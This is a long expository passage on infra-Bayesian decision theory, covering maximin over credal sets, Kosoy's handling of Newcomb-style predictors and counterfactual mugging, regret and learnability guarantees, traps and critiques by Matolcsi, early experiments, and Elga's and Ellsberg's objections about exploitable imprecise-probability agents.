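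Ingrid's policy is therefore Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior. A Bayesian with that prior is indifferent between it and the policies that tie with it, but Ingrid has a reason to prefer it. Among the policies that always bet, only tossing a fair coin for both questions guarantees five cents, because Omega could exploit any bias towards one answer. In the game where a correct "yes" pays $3 and a correct "no" pays $1, she says yes a quarter of the time by the same rule. When she has to press one of two buttons, she tosses a coin and gets 50 cents a round, without first having to learn that coins help.

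Without a hidden coin, the two sides of the formula differ. Ingrid can guarantee herself at most zero, but the right side is still five cents, because under every distribution in her set, some bet is worth at least that much. She refuses to bet, which no Bayesian with a prior from her set would do. With a hidden coin, she looks like a Bayesian with a carefully chosen prior and a good way of breaking ties.

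### Predictors who react to a policy

In the two-question game, Omega uses its predictions only to choose a question. Other predictors reward or punish an agent for what it would do in a situation that may not arise. An example is *counterfactual mugging*, which Kosoy described to Filan. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands heads. On tails, Omega pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent who would pay gains $499,950 on average, and one who would refuse gets nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, paying looks like a pure loss.

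It isn't obvious how to turn this into a credal set, because a hypothesis only describes what the agent may observe after each history, and "Omega knows what I would do" is not a statement of that form. Kosoy replaces Omega with an imaginary opponent named Murphy, after Murphy's law. Wherever Omega would make a prediction, Murphy makes a guess that the agent can't see. If the agent acts contrary to the guess, it gets a very large reward; otherwise, the game goes on as usual. Ingrid has Knightian uncertainty about the guess, so she assumes the one that is worst for her.

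Kosoy worked this out for a mugging repeated every round. The prize is 1, the payment is 0.1, and showing that Murphy guessed wrong is worth 2.

| Ingrid's policy | Murphy guesses she pays | Murphy guesses she refuses | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay when asked | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95 | 0.45 |
| refuse when asked | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

She pays, and 0.45 a round is what a paying agent gets when Omega predicts correctly. Wrong predictions are so good for her that they are never the worst case, so she plans as if Omega will be right.

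One reader objected that Newcomb's problem already specifies that an agent who takes only the closed box gets nothing if Omega predicted it would take both, so a theory that replaces this outcome with a huge reward seems to be solving a different problem. Kosoy answered that a good predictor never gives the agent a chance to see the reward, so nothing the agent observes contradicts its belief in the reward. Anyone watching from outside would see the agent take one box and collect the million. She thinks it is a mistake to look for an observer-independent fact about what would have happened. The reply seems good enough if the aim is an agent that behaves well, though some people will find the belief itself hard to accept.

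A later version makes the infinite reward less arbitrary. Kosoy told Filan on AXRP that a wrong prediction can lead to an empty credal set, which represents a contradiction. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the infinite reward follows from treating a wrong prediction as impossible.

The method can fail when Murphy's guess about what the agent would do is never tested. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and Omega puts in the million only if it predicts that an agent who saw the million would leave the $1,000 behind. Murphy can guess that Ingrid would take both, and leave the box empty. She then never sees a full box, so she can't prove the guess wrong, and her worst case is $1,000 whatever she planned to do. Kosoy's condition for the method to work, *pseudocausality*, is that an agent isn't made worse off by what it would do in situations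 that have probability zero.

Adding a little noise avoids this problem. If the box is accidentally full one time in a hundred, Ingrid can sometimes test the guess, and a reward of about $100 million for catching Murphy is enough to rule out the bad case. The agent can also add noise by occasionally acting at random. Kosoy called these fixes a little hacky, although learning algorithms often need some random exploration anyway.

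A hidden coin causes a different problem. In the repeated mugging, if Murphy had to guess without seeing her coin, Ingrid could pay three times out of four and count on 0.7125 a round, because either guess would often be wrong. A real Omega that knew her odds would not be caught out like this. Kosoy therefore uses a different test for predictors who forecast probabilities. Suppose Newcomb's problem repeats, and p is the probability Omega gives to Ingrid taking one box. An imaginary gambler wins 1/p − 1 dollars each time she takes one box and loses $1 each time she takes both. If p is accurate, he gains nothing on average, since

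p(1/p − 1) − (1 − p) = 0.

Each hypothesis sets a limit on the gambler's winnings, and exceeding that limit counts as a wrong guess. If Ingrid always takes one box, the gambler never loses, so Omega soon has to start predicting her correctly. For example, if his winnings must stay below $10, Omega can put p at 50% or less in at most nine rounds.

With a fixed $1 stake, however, luck alone would eventually push the gambler's winnings past any limit, even if Ingrid really did take one box half the time and Omega correctly forecast 50% forever. It is safer to let him start with $1 and stake only money he has. His chance of ever reaching n dollars against accurate forecasts is then at most 1 in n.

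### Why the worst case

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what it can't know. One reader of the infra-Bayesian posts objected that in the worst case you have a stroke in the next few seconds, and that nobody sensible picks a policy by how it does then. Kosoy replied that a hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and that an agent who learns that hypothesis will plan accordingly. In the two-question game, Ingrid assumes the worst about Omega's choice of question but not about the answers, so her worst case for betting is −$0.475 rather than −$1.

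Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a more formal defence in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). The usual derivation of expected utility relies on an *independence* axiom, under which an agent that is indifferent between f and g should also be indifferent between a coin toss for f or h and a coin toss for g or h. Ingrid breaks this axiom when her interval for p runs from 0.4 to 0.6. She values "yes" and "no" equally, at −$0.16. Let f be "yes", and let g and h both be "no". The toss for f or h is worth $0.05 to her, but the toss for g or h always gives "no", so it is worth −$0.16.

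Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when h's payoff is certain, as it is for refusing. To Ingrid, a coin toss between "yes" and refusing is worth −$0.08, as is one between "no" and refusing. They add *uncertainty aversion*, which requires that an agent indifferent between two options never consider a coin toss between them worse than either. They prove that anyone who satisfies these two axioms and a few routine ones acts as if maximising the lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions.

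In their framework, the coin lands after the state of the world is settled, so it is a hidden coin. If the adversary could see it, tossing between yes and no would still be worth −$0.16, and Ingrid would gain nothing from hedging. The theorem also gives little reason to adopt maximin to a Bayesian who finds the full independence axiom compelling, but it does show that maximin follows from a fairly small weakening of the usual assumptions.

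Kosoy has said that such a defence may be possible, but her own argument is about guarantees. If the true distribution is in Ingrid's set, Ingrid earns at least her worst-case value on average, because the truth can't be worse than the worst member. No other policy can guarantee more from the same information. Bob is guaranteed his expected utility on average only if his prior is right. Kosoy considers Ingrid's kind of guarantee especially useful for a learning agent, which can then exploit any true property of its environment that it can understand.

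*Minimax regret* is another rule that provides a guarantee. A policy's regret under a distribution is how far it falls short of the best policy for that distribution, and the agent chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose Ingrid has no hidden coin and thinks p is between 0.45 and 0.9. Saying yes could lose her 5.5 cents on average, so by maximin she refuses, even though saying yes could also make her 89 cents. Her regret could reach 89 cents if she refuses but only 21 cents if she says yes, so by minimax regret she says yes, as many people would.

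Kosoy answers that minimax regret is a special case of maximin. The agent subtracts the best attainable payoff under each distribution from the policy's payoff there, then chooses the policy that maximises the worst-case difference. This requires a hypothesis more general than a plain credal set, one that can pair each distribution with its own added constant. She admits that this generality is also a drawback, because a framework that can express almost any goal places few constraints on the agent.

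The *Hurwicz rule* gives some weight to the best case as well. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in 1951 for situations where evidence is very sparse. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) defines it as picking the option with the highest weighted average of worst-case and best-case utility. Applied to a credal set, with weight t on the worst case, it values betting on both of Omega's questions at

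−0.475t + 0.575(1 − t) = 0.575 − 1.05t.

An agent that follows this rule without a hidden coin bets whenever t is below about 0.55. An agent that weighs the best and worst cases equally has t = 0.5, so it keeps betting against Omega and loses as much as Bob.

In 2021, Kosoy showed that maximin can reproduce the Hurwicz rule's choice if one changes the set of distributions. Let a* be the option the Hurwicz rule picks, μ* the distribution in the set that is best for a*, and t the weight the rule puts on the worst case. The new set replaces each distribution P with the mixture tP + (1 − t)μ*. For a*, the worst case over the new set equals its Hurwicz value over the original set. For any other option, the worst case is at most its original Hurwicz value, because μ* may not be that option's best case. So a* is also the maximin choice for the new set.

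If t = 0.4 and the agent breaks ties in favour of saying yes to both questions, the new set describes an Omega that has a 60% chance of helping, by looking for questions whose answer is yes, and a 40% chance of doing anything at all. Saying yes is worth 0.4 × (−0.475) + 0.6 × 0.575 = $0.155 in the worst case, so a maximin agent with this set bets. But the Omega it faces isn't in the set, so the agent isn't guaranteed this amount. Although the reduction is valid, it recasts the Hurwicz rule as maximin only by building optimism into the agent's beliefs.

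Kosoy concluded that, to a first approximation, there is no need to study Hurwicz agents separately. If the original prior favours simple hypotheses, the transformed one usually does too, as long as the utility function is simple and t isn't too small. At t = 0 the set shrinks to a single distribution and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. Cole Wyeth, lead author on the paper about players who share a reflective oracle, replied in 2025 that this doesn't show that maximin is fundamental. He thought it showed that priors favouring simplicity resemble, or even justify, rules like Hurwicz's. Kosoy answered that she had meant only to show that someone who already accepts the Hurwicz rule can switch to maximin with little loss, not to justify the rule.

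Wyeth's point seems right, since a translation between two rules can't show which is more basic, but Kosoy has proposed a test that might. A rule passes if a single learning policy can, in the long run, get close to the best value the rule allows under every hypothesis in a broad class. Maximin passes for classes in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes, and so does the Hurwicz rule. Adding together the worst cases of two different rewards fails in general. Some very optimistic rules also pass, but they amount to assuming that uncertainty will resolve in the agent's favor. Whether any other continuous rule passes is an open problem. If none does, Kosoy would count that as a new argument for maximin, based on what an agent can learn.

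## Learning which constraints hold, and what caution costs

In the examples so far, Ingrid had one credal set and took it for granted. A learning agent starts with many, such as one for "every even bit is zero" and one for "every third bit is one", and has to find out which of them contain the truth. Ingrid gives each set an ordinary prior weight, finds a policy's worst case within each set, and averages the results:

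V(π) = w₁ × (worst case of π in set 1) + w₂ × (worst case of π in set 2) + …

This is Bob's expected utility if every set contains a single distribution, and plain maximin if one set has all the weight. She revises the weights by a generalisation of Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

Suppose Ingrid's coin is visible and she has two sets for the two-question game. In the first, which has weight w, the asker is honest and picks questions without regard to the answers. In the second, Omega may pick them however it likes. Answering both questions is worth five cents in the first set and −$0.475 in the worst case of the second, so for a single round

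V(answer) = 0.05w − 0.475(1 − w) = 0.525w − 0.475.

Refusing pays nothing, so Ingrid bets only if w is above 0.475/0.525, or about 0.905. Even if she is 90% sure that the asker is honest, she refuses. If the asker is honest, refusing costs her five cents a round.

The threshold is high mainly because the bonus is small. If a right answer paid $2, betting would be worth 50 cents against an honest asker and −$0.25 against the worst Omega, so she would bet whenever w was above one third. She would be much more cautious if she put both possibilities into one set without weights. Betting would then be worth −$0.475 at the original odds, however likely the asker was to be honest. Her caution therefore depends heavily on which uncertainties her designer gives weights to and which ones the designer leaves to the worst case.

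### Betting to find out

When Ingrid refuses a bet, she learns nothing about how it would have gone, so if she looked only one round ahead, she might keep refusing an honest asker forever. But she chooses a policy for the whole game, and in a long game the possible loss from one trial bet is small compared with the total at stake.

Suppose there are 10,000 rounds. Ingrid answers every question until one more loss would leave her more than $50 down, then refuses from then on, so she can't lose more than $50 whatever Omega does. If the asker is honest, she has about a 1% chance of ever reaching that limit, so she makes at least $494 on average out of a possible $500. The policy is therefore worth at least 494w − 50(1 − w) dollars to her, which is positive once w is above about 9%. With a smaller limit, the policy would be worthwhile at even lower values of w.

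With this policy, she does nearly as well under each set as if she had known from the start which one was true. Against an honest asker, she falls short of the possible five cents a round by less than a tenth of a cent. If Omega can do anything, she could guarantee herself at most zero, and she falls short of that by at most half a cent a round. If she lets the budget grow slowly with the length of the game, both shortfalls per round approach zero as the game gets longer.

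Omega could try to fool her by picking questions honestly at first, but she makes money while it does. Her limit applies to her total, so a hostile Omega can take back at most what she has won plus another $50.

### The learning guarantee

The general theory measures this kind of shortfall as *regret*. The regret of a policy under a set is the set's maximin value times the number of rounds, minus the policy's expected total reward in the worst environment the set allows. A collection of sets is *learnable* if, for a long enough game, one policy has almost no regret per round under every set in the collection.

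Ingrid's guarantee follows from this definition. If the true environment has a property in her prior, and the properties in her prior are learnable, then in the long run her average reward is at least that property's maximin value. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that if the environment has several of these properties, she does at least about as well as the highest of their maximin values.

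The policy that maximises V inherits this guarantee. If some policy has a regret of at most ε per round under every set, then its weighted average regret is also at most ε, and Ingrid's can't be higher because she minimises that average. No regret is negative, so her regret under a set with weight w is at most ε/w. She may therefore take a long time to exploit a property she considered unlikely at the start, but she will eventually do so.

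Ingrid can also benefit from properties that constrain Omega only loosely. Suppose that under one of her sets, Omega has at most a 5% chance of using its foresight in each round and otherwise picks the question at random. Answering is then worth at least 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.475, or about 2.4 cents. If this property holds, she will eventually average at least that much per round, even though she never learns when Omega will use its foresight or how it predicts her.

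This is a good answer to the charge that Ingrid is paranoid. Although she plans for the worst within each set, she can learn that the world is more favorable than the most pessimistic set allows. She needs only one true property that is simple enough to represent and worth exploiting, whereas Bob's guarantee requires the whole truth to be among his hypotheses. But the answer depends on her prior. If none of her sets limits what Omega can do, her guarantee without a hidden coin is zero, and she may forgo an honest asker's five cents.

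### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Not every collection of properties is learnable. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of an agent whose first move sends it to heaven or hell forever. Under one hypothesis, action A leads to heaven and action B to hell, and under the other the reverse is true. Whichever action the agent takes, it has enormous regret under one of the hypotheses, and it can't use what it learns. Choices like this are called *traps*. Matolcsi points out that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what to do when there may be traps, and that the real world is full of them, death being the most obvious.

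If there are no traps, learning can be quite simple. The standard example is a *bandit* problem, in which the agent pulls one of several arms each round and the result depends only on that arm. In the infra-Bayesian version, each arm has a credal set instead of a fixed distribution, and an adversary chooses from this set each round. Matolcsi's proof that such problems are always learnable uses an obvious policy. The agent plays the arm with the highest average reward so far and tries the others occasionally, less often as time goes on. The adversary can get the agent to play a poor arm only by making that arm give high rewards. Once the rewards drop, the arm's average falls and the agent switches.

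Kosoy has pointed out that an existing algorithm called Exp3 works for any finite list of *episodic* hypotheses, in which time is divided into episodes and nothing carries over from one to the next. Exp3 chooses at random among a fixed list of options, favouring those that have earned high rewards. In the long run it earns almost as much as the best single option would have, even if an opponent sets the rewards. Here each option is a hypothesis, and choosing it means following its maximin policy for one episode. The policy of a true hypothesis earns at least that hypothesis's maximin value on average, whatever the environment does, so Exp3 earns nearly that much too.

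The agent can also learn in worlds where its actions have lasting effects, provided that it can recover from them. Matolcsi reports that Kosoy proved this for worlds with finitely many states where the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does. The betting game meets this condition as long as Ingrid can afford her losses, since bankruptcy would be a trap, a state she could not leave.

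### How fast the agent can learn

The two-question game is a bandit problem if an arm is a plan for one round. "Say yes to both" is one arm, and its credal set allows any probability of winning between 1/4 and 3/4. The arm "refuse both" always has a payoff of zero. The adversary moves after the agent picks an arm, so it can see the result of any coin the agent used to choose. Flipping a hidden coin therefore has to be a separate arm, with a winning probability of exactly 1/2.

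Exp3's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of arms times the number of rounds, so this bound gives no guarantee when there are infinitely many arms. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), handles this case by assuming that the credal sets change in a regular way from arm to arm. In one of its examples, an algorithm sets the traffic lights in a town where some residents drive to the beach and others to the cinema. The expected total number of these trips is constant but unknown. The split between the two destinations may change from day to day, and may even jump when a light's duration crosses some threshold.

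Standard bandit theory doesn't cover this example. Its *stochastic* version requires each setting of the lights to have a fixed expected result. Its *adversarial* version doesn't, but when there are infinitely many settings, it requires each day's result to vary with the setting in a regular way. Kosoy proves that the algorithm's total regret over N days still grows only about as fast as √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per day roughly halves when the period is four times as long.

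This result is weaker than the usual kind for adversarial problems, because the thesis compares the algorithm only with what it could have guaranteed had it known the constraints. The usual comparison is with the best fixed choice in hindsight, which may do much better if the adversary turns out to be mild. But that standard can be too demanding. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret measured in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode, whatever algorithm the agent uses.

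Their own paper covers a much wider range of problems. An action can be a whole plan for an episode, and the environment can respond to everything that has happened so far, as long as it stays within the credal set for that action. They have in mind agents such as a household robot that can predict objects fairly well but can describe the people around it only by a set of distributions. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they reduce the growth of regret over T episodes from about T^(2/3) to about √T. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret over a million episodes falls from 10,000 to 1,000.

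Appel and Kosoy don't provide a fast algorithm, which matters because Ingrid's computing power is limited. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm for a class with infinitely many arms that Kosoy's thesis had shown to be learnable. In this setting, arms are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and each hypothesis is a list of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. The adversary can choose any distribution of outcomes whose average satisfies the equations.

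The algorithm starts with a small region of average outcomes that it treats as possible for each arm. It picks the arm whose worst outcome within the region is best and plays it repeatedly. If the average result falls inside the region, the agent has earned about as much as it planned for. If the result falls outside, the algorithm enlarges the region to include it. The number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so the agent can't earn much less than it planned for very often.

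This agent judges each arm by its worst case, but it begins by assuming that few bad outcomes are possible and adds more only when it observes them. If the true constraints allow a terrible outcome that the adversary never causes, the agent never needs to learn that it was possible.

The first version of the algorithm has regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds. A second version stops playing an arm as soon as the results look wrong, which reduces the regret to about √T, the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. The authors credit this improvement to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes. The proof requires the solution set of the equations to pass through the interior of the ball of outcomes, not only touch its edge, because otherwise a tiny error in the estimated constraints could greatly change which outcomes look possible.

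Small changes to the setting make the problem *NP-hard*, which means that probably no fast algorithm exists. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. This is discouraging because the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes naturally form a simplex. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. So although Ingrid can use credal sets to describe a world she can't compute, deciding what to do in it may still take more computation than she has.

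### What the guarantee does not rule out

The guarantee puts a floor under Ingrid's total earnings but allows her to behave foolishly while her earnings are above it. Suppose Omega may do anything, so her floor is about zero, and it first lets her win $300. With the trial budget described earlier, she will keep betting after Omega turns hostile until she has lost the $300 and another $50, though most people would stop sooner.

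Matolcsi concludes that the general guarantees proved so far for infra-Bayesian agents are "pretty weak", although he thinks the theory may be a step in the right direction. A small example that Kosoy gave in the discussion under Matolcsi's post illustrates the complaint. In each round the agent observes either p, which carries no loss, or q, which carries a loss of 1. It also chooses between action a, which adds no loss, and action b, which adds a loss of 0.1 and has no benefit. If the agent knows nothing about the environment, its worst case is to see q forever. Since p never appears in that case, taking b whenever it has just seen p has the same worst-case loss as never taking b. The maximin rule therefore allows the agent to take b after every p, even though this only adds to its loss.

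Matolcsi illustrates this with a hot stove. An agent has learned that touching the stove always burns its hand, and it assumes the worst about everything it can't explain. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. None of its hypotheses explains such good luck in a world it assumed was hostile, so its guarantee no longer stops it from touching the stove.

The agent can avoid this if it knows a property that accounts for most of its good luck. Suppose it watches a stream of bits that it can't influence and loses $1 for every 1. It can also throw away a dollar in any round, for no benefit. The stream has a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and a 0 everywhere else. About 60.8% of positions are square-free, so the bits cost the agent about 60.8 cents a round on average.

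Suppose one of the agent's hypotheses is that every position divisible by 4 or 9 has a 0, and that the other bits can be anything. This is true of the square-free stream. Two thirds of positions are divisible by neither number, so a sensible agent loses at most 66.7 cents a round. An agent with almost no regret under this hypothesis can't lose much more than that on any stream that satisfies it, so on the square-free stream it can waste at most about 5.9 cents a round. If it also knows that positions divisible by 25 have a 0, the limit falls to about 3.2 cents.

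No such limit applies to a classical learner whose hypotheses are all finite-state machines. Each hypothesis makes a long square-free pattern extremely improbable, so the learner could waste a dollar a round whenever it sees the pattern and still have almost no regret under any of them. Matolcsi counts this difference as a real advantage for infra-Bayesianism. An agent that follows the best policy for its prior is harder to mislead than one that merely has low regret. However, he shows that under some contrived priors, agents of either kind will keep making sacrifices because of promises in Morse code that never come true.

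Matolcsi doubts that the stove problem can be fixed by adding hypotheses such as "the stove burns, and my average loss from everything else is at most some fixed amount", because someone has to choose the period for the average. An environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck would violate the bound for any fixed period. An average over the agent's whole life depends on how long the agent lives, and properties like that can make learning impossible. For example, to test the idea that a stove turns things to gold after burning you for half your life, you would have to spend half your life touching it.

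Kosoy replied that an agent might touch the stove because it is exploring, and that early chemists must also have looked foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already learned that the stove burns, and he found it odd that a change in the weather could undo that learning. Kosoy agreed that low regret alone doesn't rule this out, but she expected that natural learning algorithms would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. She then proposed a stricter requirement, that the agent's policy should still be best when there is a little noise, but soon found problems with that too. She tentatively concluded that with a rich enough prior, an agent may never be entirely sure that touching the stove is pointless.

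Her replies make the foolish behaviour seem unlikely in practice, but Matolcsi was asking for a proof. The existing proofs support a claim about the agent's total reward, but they show much less about whether it acts sensibly along the way.

### The first experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated decisions. The agent stores a credal set by its corners, which is enough to find any policy's worst case. At each step it picks the policy with the best worst case from a list of candidates, follows it, and updates on the result. It can combine hypotheses either by weighting them or by pooling them without weights and assuming the worst. As a check, the researchers gave it only ordinary weighted hypotheses,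 and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

The first comparison uses two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The first arm gives 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism can change these probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first arm could average as little as 0.3.

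This doesn't show much about Bayesian agents, because Aryal and colleagues gave theirs priors that put all the weight on one corner of the allowed range. They concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also play the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't learn anything here either. If the first arm paid 70% of the time and the second 40%, it would stay with the second forever and lose an average of 0.3 a round. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since the first arm's payoffs might be a trap, but that holds only because the agent has a single credal set. Given a second hypothesis on which the first arm reliably pays more than 0.6, a learner like Ingrid could discover that the first arm is better and switch.

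The second comparison does involve learning. One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not a safe one, pulling the better arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents assign probabilities to which arm is better and to whether the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigns them only to which arm is better. The table gives the results for Bayesians that always take the action with the highest expected value.

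| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and exactly as well as one with the right prior. When nearly all worlds are safe, it does much worse than the Bayesian. The results are consistent with a run of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent plays the dangerous arm. If those figures are right, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 in the safe setting means that it played the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. Medians don't reflect rare catastrophes, but even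 with those included, the Bayesian's average regret in the safe setting should be only about 7.

The Bayesian also fails this badly only if its prior is very wrong. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, the better arm earns 0.4 more per round than the other in a safe world and 9.6 less in a risky one. A Bayesian should therefore avoid that arm if it thinks the probability of a risky world is above 4%. One that had no idea and assigned 50% would play as cautiously as the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment does show that leaving out a prior protects an agent from having a bad one, and that this protection can mean giving up a lot of reward. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't require that loss, though, because the designers chose to pool the safe and risky worlds without weights. Ingrid could give them weights, as she did with the honest asker and Omega, but then a bad choice of weights could hurt her too.

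Of these experiments, the closest to the betting game against Omega is a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. The agent takes only the closed box when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, which is the best policy, but it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. A test of Kosoy's argument would need a Bayesian learner and an infra-Bayesian one, neither told how the opponent picks its questions, and an opponent that runs a copy of each learner before asking.

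## Whether the quasi-Bayesian agent can be exploited in turn

Ingrid's caution protects her from Omega, but other bookies might be able to exploit it. Philosophers and economists studied agents with sets of probabilities long before infra-Bayesianism, and they found two ways such an agent seems to act against its own interests. It may turn down a pair of bets that together would have made money for certain, and it may make a plan and then pay to abandon it.

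### Two bets that make money together

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Many philosophers think that this evidence doesn't support any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and that a reasonable person could only give a range, such as 10% to 80%. Elga disagrees. His argument uses two bets on some claim H, offered one right after the other:

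- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Anyone who takes both bets wins $5 whatever happens. An agent who assigns H a single probability p values bet A at 15 − 25p dollars and bet B at 25p − 10 dollars. Bet A's value is positive when p is below 60%, and bet B's is positive when p is above 40%, so Bob always takes at least one of them. If Ingrid's range is 10% to 80%, her worst cases are as follows.

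| Bets taken | Least favourable p | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.8 | −$5.00 |
| B only | 0.1 | −$7.50 |
| both | any | $5.00 |
| neither | any | $0 |

If she judges each bet on its own, she refuses both and misses a guaranteed $5. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent who knows from the start that both bets are coming will take at least one. He argues that the usual decision rules for sets of probabilities, including maximin, allow an agent to refuse both.

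He was wrong about maximin. Ingrid picks a plan for the whole sequence, and "take both" has the best worst case in the table. She also has no reason to change her mind after taking bet A, because adding bet B raises her worst case from −$5 to $5.

An agent that decides one bet at a time gets the same result, provided it can foresee its own choices. Mahtani (2016) explains in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that such an agent knows it will take B if it has taken A and refuse B if it has refused A. Its first decision is therefore between $5 and nothing, and it takes A. Elga (2012) accepted this correction, which came from Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*.

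Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* proves that the agent won't refuse both bets, whatever its range of probabilities. If the bottom of the range is above 40%, bet B is worth taking by itself. If the bottom is 40% or lower, refusing bet A guarantees at most zero, while taking it guarantees at least $5 because B can follow. Some other rules fail Elga's test. One permits any choice that is best under at least one distribution in the set, so taking and refusing bet B can both be permissible. The agent then can't work out in advance what it will do, and it may end up refusing both bets.

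### When nobody mentions the second bet

If Ingrid doesn't know that B is coming, she refuses A, then refuses B, and misses out on the $5. Bob takes at least one of the bets even without being told about B, so he has a real advantage here.

It is less clear that Ingrid has been irrational. Elga's premise covers only agents who know about both bets. He gives no further argument for it, but asks the reader to picture such an agent refusing both bets and agree that something has gone wrong. Chandler thinks this is too little support for such a strong conclusion. He proves a version of the premise for maximin, but it also assumes the agent is sure that it will choose rationally later, keep the same opinion of H and remember what it did.

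Ingrid doesn't need to be certain that B will follow, either. Suppose she thinks it will follow with probability q, whether or not H is true. Taking A, and then B if she gets the chance, is worth at least

5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5 dollars,

so she takes A if she thinks the second offer is more likely than not.

If she has no reason to expect a second bet, refusing the first is arguably sensible. Someone who knew whether H was true could offer only the losing bet, and an agent whose probability for H stayed at 45% would accept it either way. In the two-question game, Omega exploits the same willingness to bet that earns Bob $5 in Elga's example.

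Mahtani also objects that the maximin defence needs agents who can predict their own choices. If someone is asked to pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains in London at midday on some distant New Year's Day, they will probably waver and then decide on a whim. She considers this instability typical of imprecise opinions. People like this can't count on taking B after taking A, so they can't treat the two bets as a package.

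This seems right about people, but Ingrid follows a fixed rule and chooses her plan all at once, so she doesn't have to forecast her own moods. Elga's original argument may not apply to her either. It concerns perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, and he grants in a footnote that it doesn't count against maximin as a rule for less than ideal agents. Ingrid uses sets because her computing power is limited.

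Suppose Ingrid judges each bet separately and takes only those with an expected value of zero or more under every distribution in her set. She may miss gains this way, but as long as her set stays the same, a bookie can no more make a classical Dutch book against her than against Bob. That protection can fail when she learns something and has to change the set.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. One third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball, and Ingrid can hold a ticket that pays $1 if the ball is the colour named on the ticket.

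| Ticket pays on | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 2/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |

Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, and also prefer betting on black-or-yellow to betting on red-or-yellow. Maximin gives both preferences, but no single probability for black fits both, because the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3.

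Now suppose that Ingrid holds the black-or-yellow ticket and hears that the ball is not yellow. The obvious way to update a set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. If a distribution gave black the probability x, it now gives red

(1/3) / (1/3 + x).

As x runs from 0 to 2/3, this falls from 1 to 1/3, while the probability of black rises from 0 to 2/3. Ingrid therefore values a red ticket at 1/3 and a black ticket at 0. Her own ticket can now pay only on black, so she would give up to 33 cents to swap it for red. (With a hidden coin she would prefer to swap half the time, which by her new reckoning guarantees 1/2.)

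But if she swaps whenever the ball isn't yellow, she in effect holds a red-or-yellow ticket. That ticket guarantees only 1/3, while the plan she gave up guaranteed 2/3. An agent like this is dynamically inconsistent, because after updating it no longer wants to carry out the plan it judged best beforehand.

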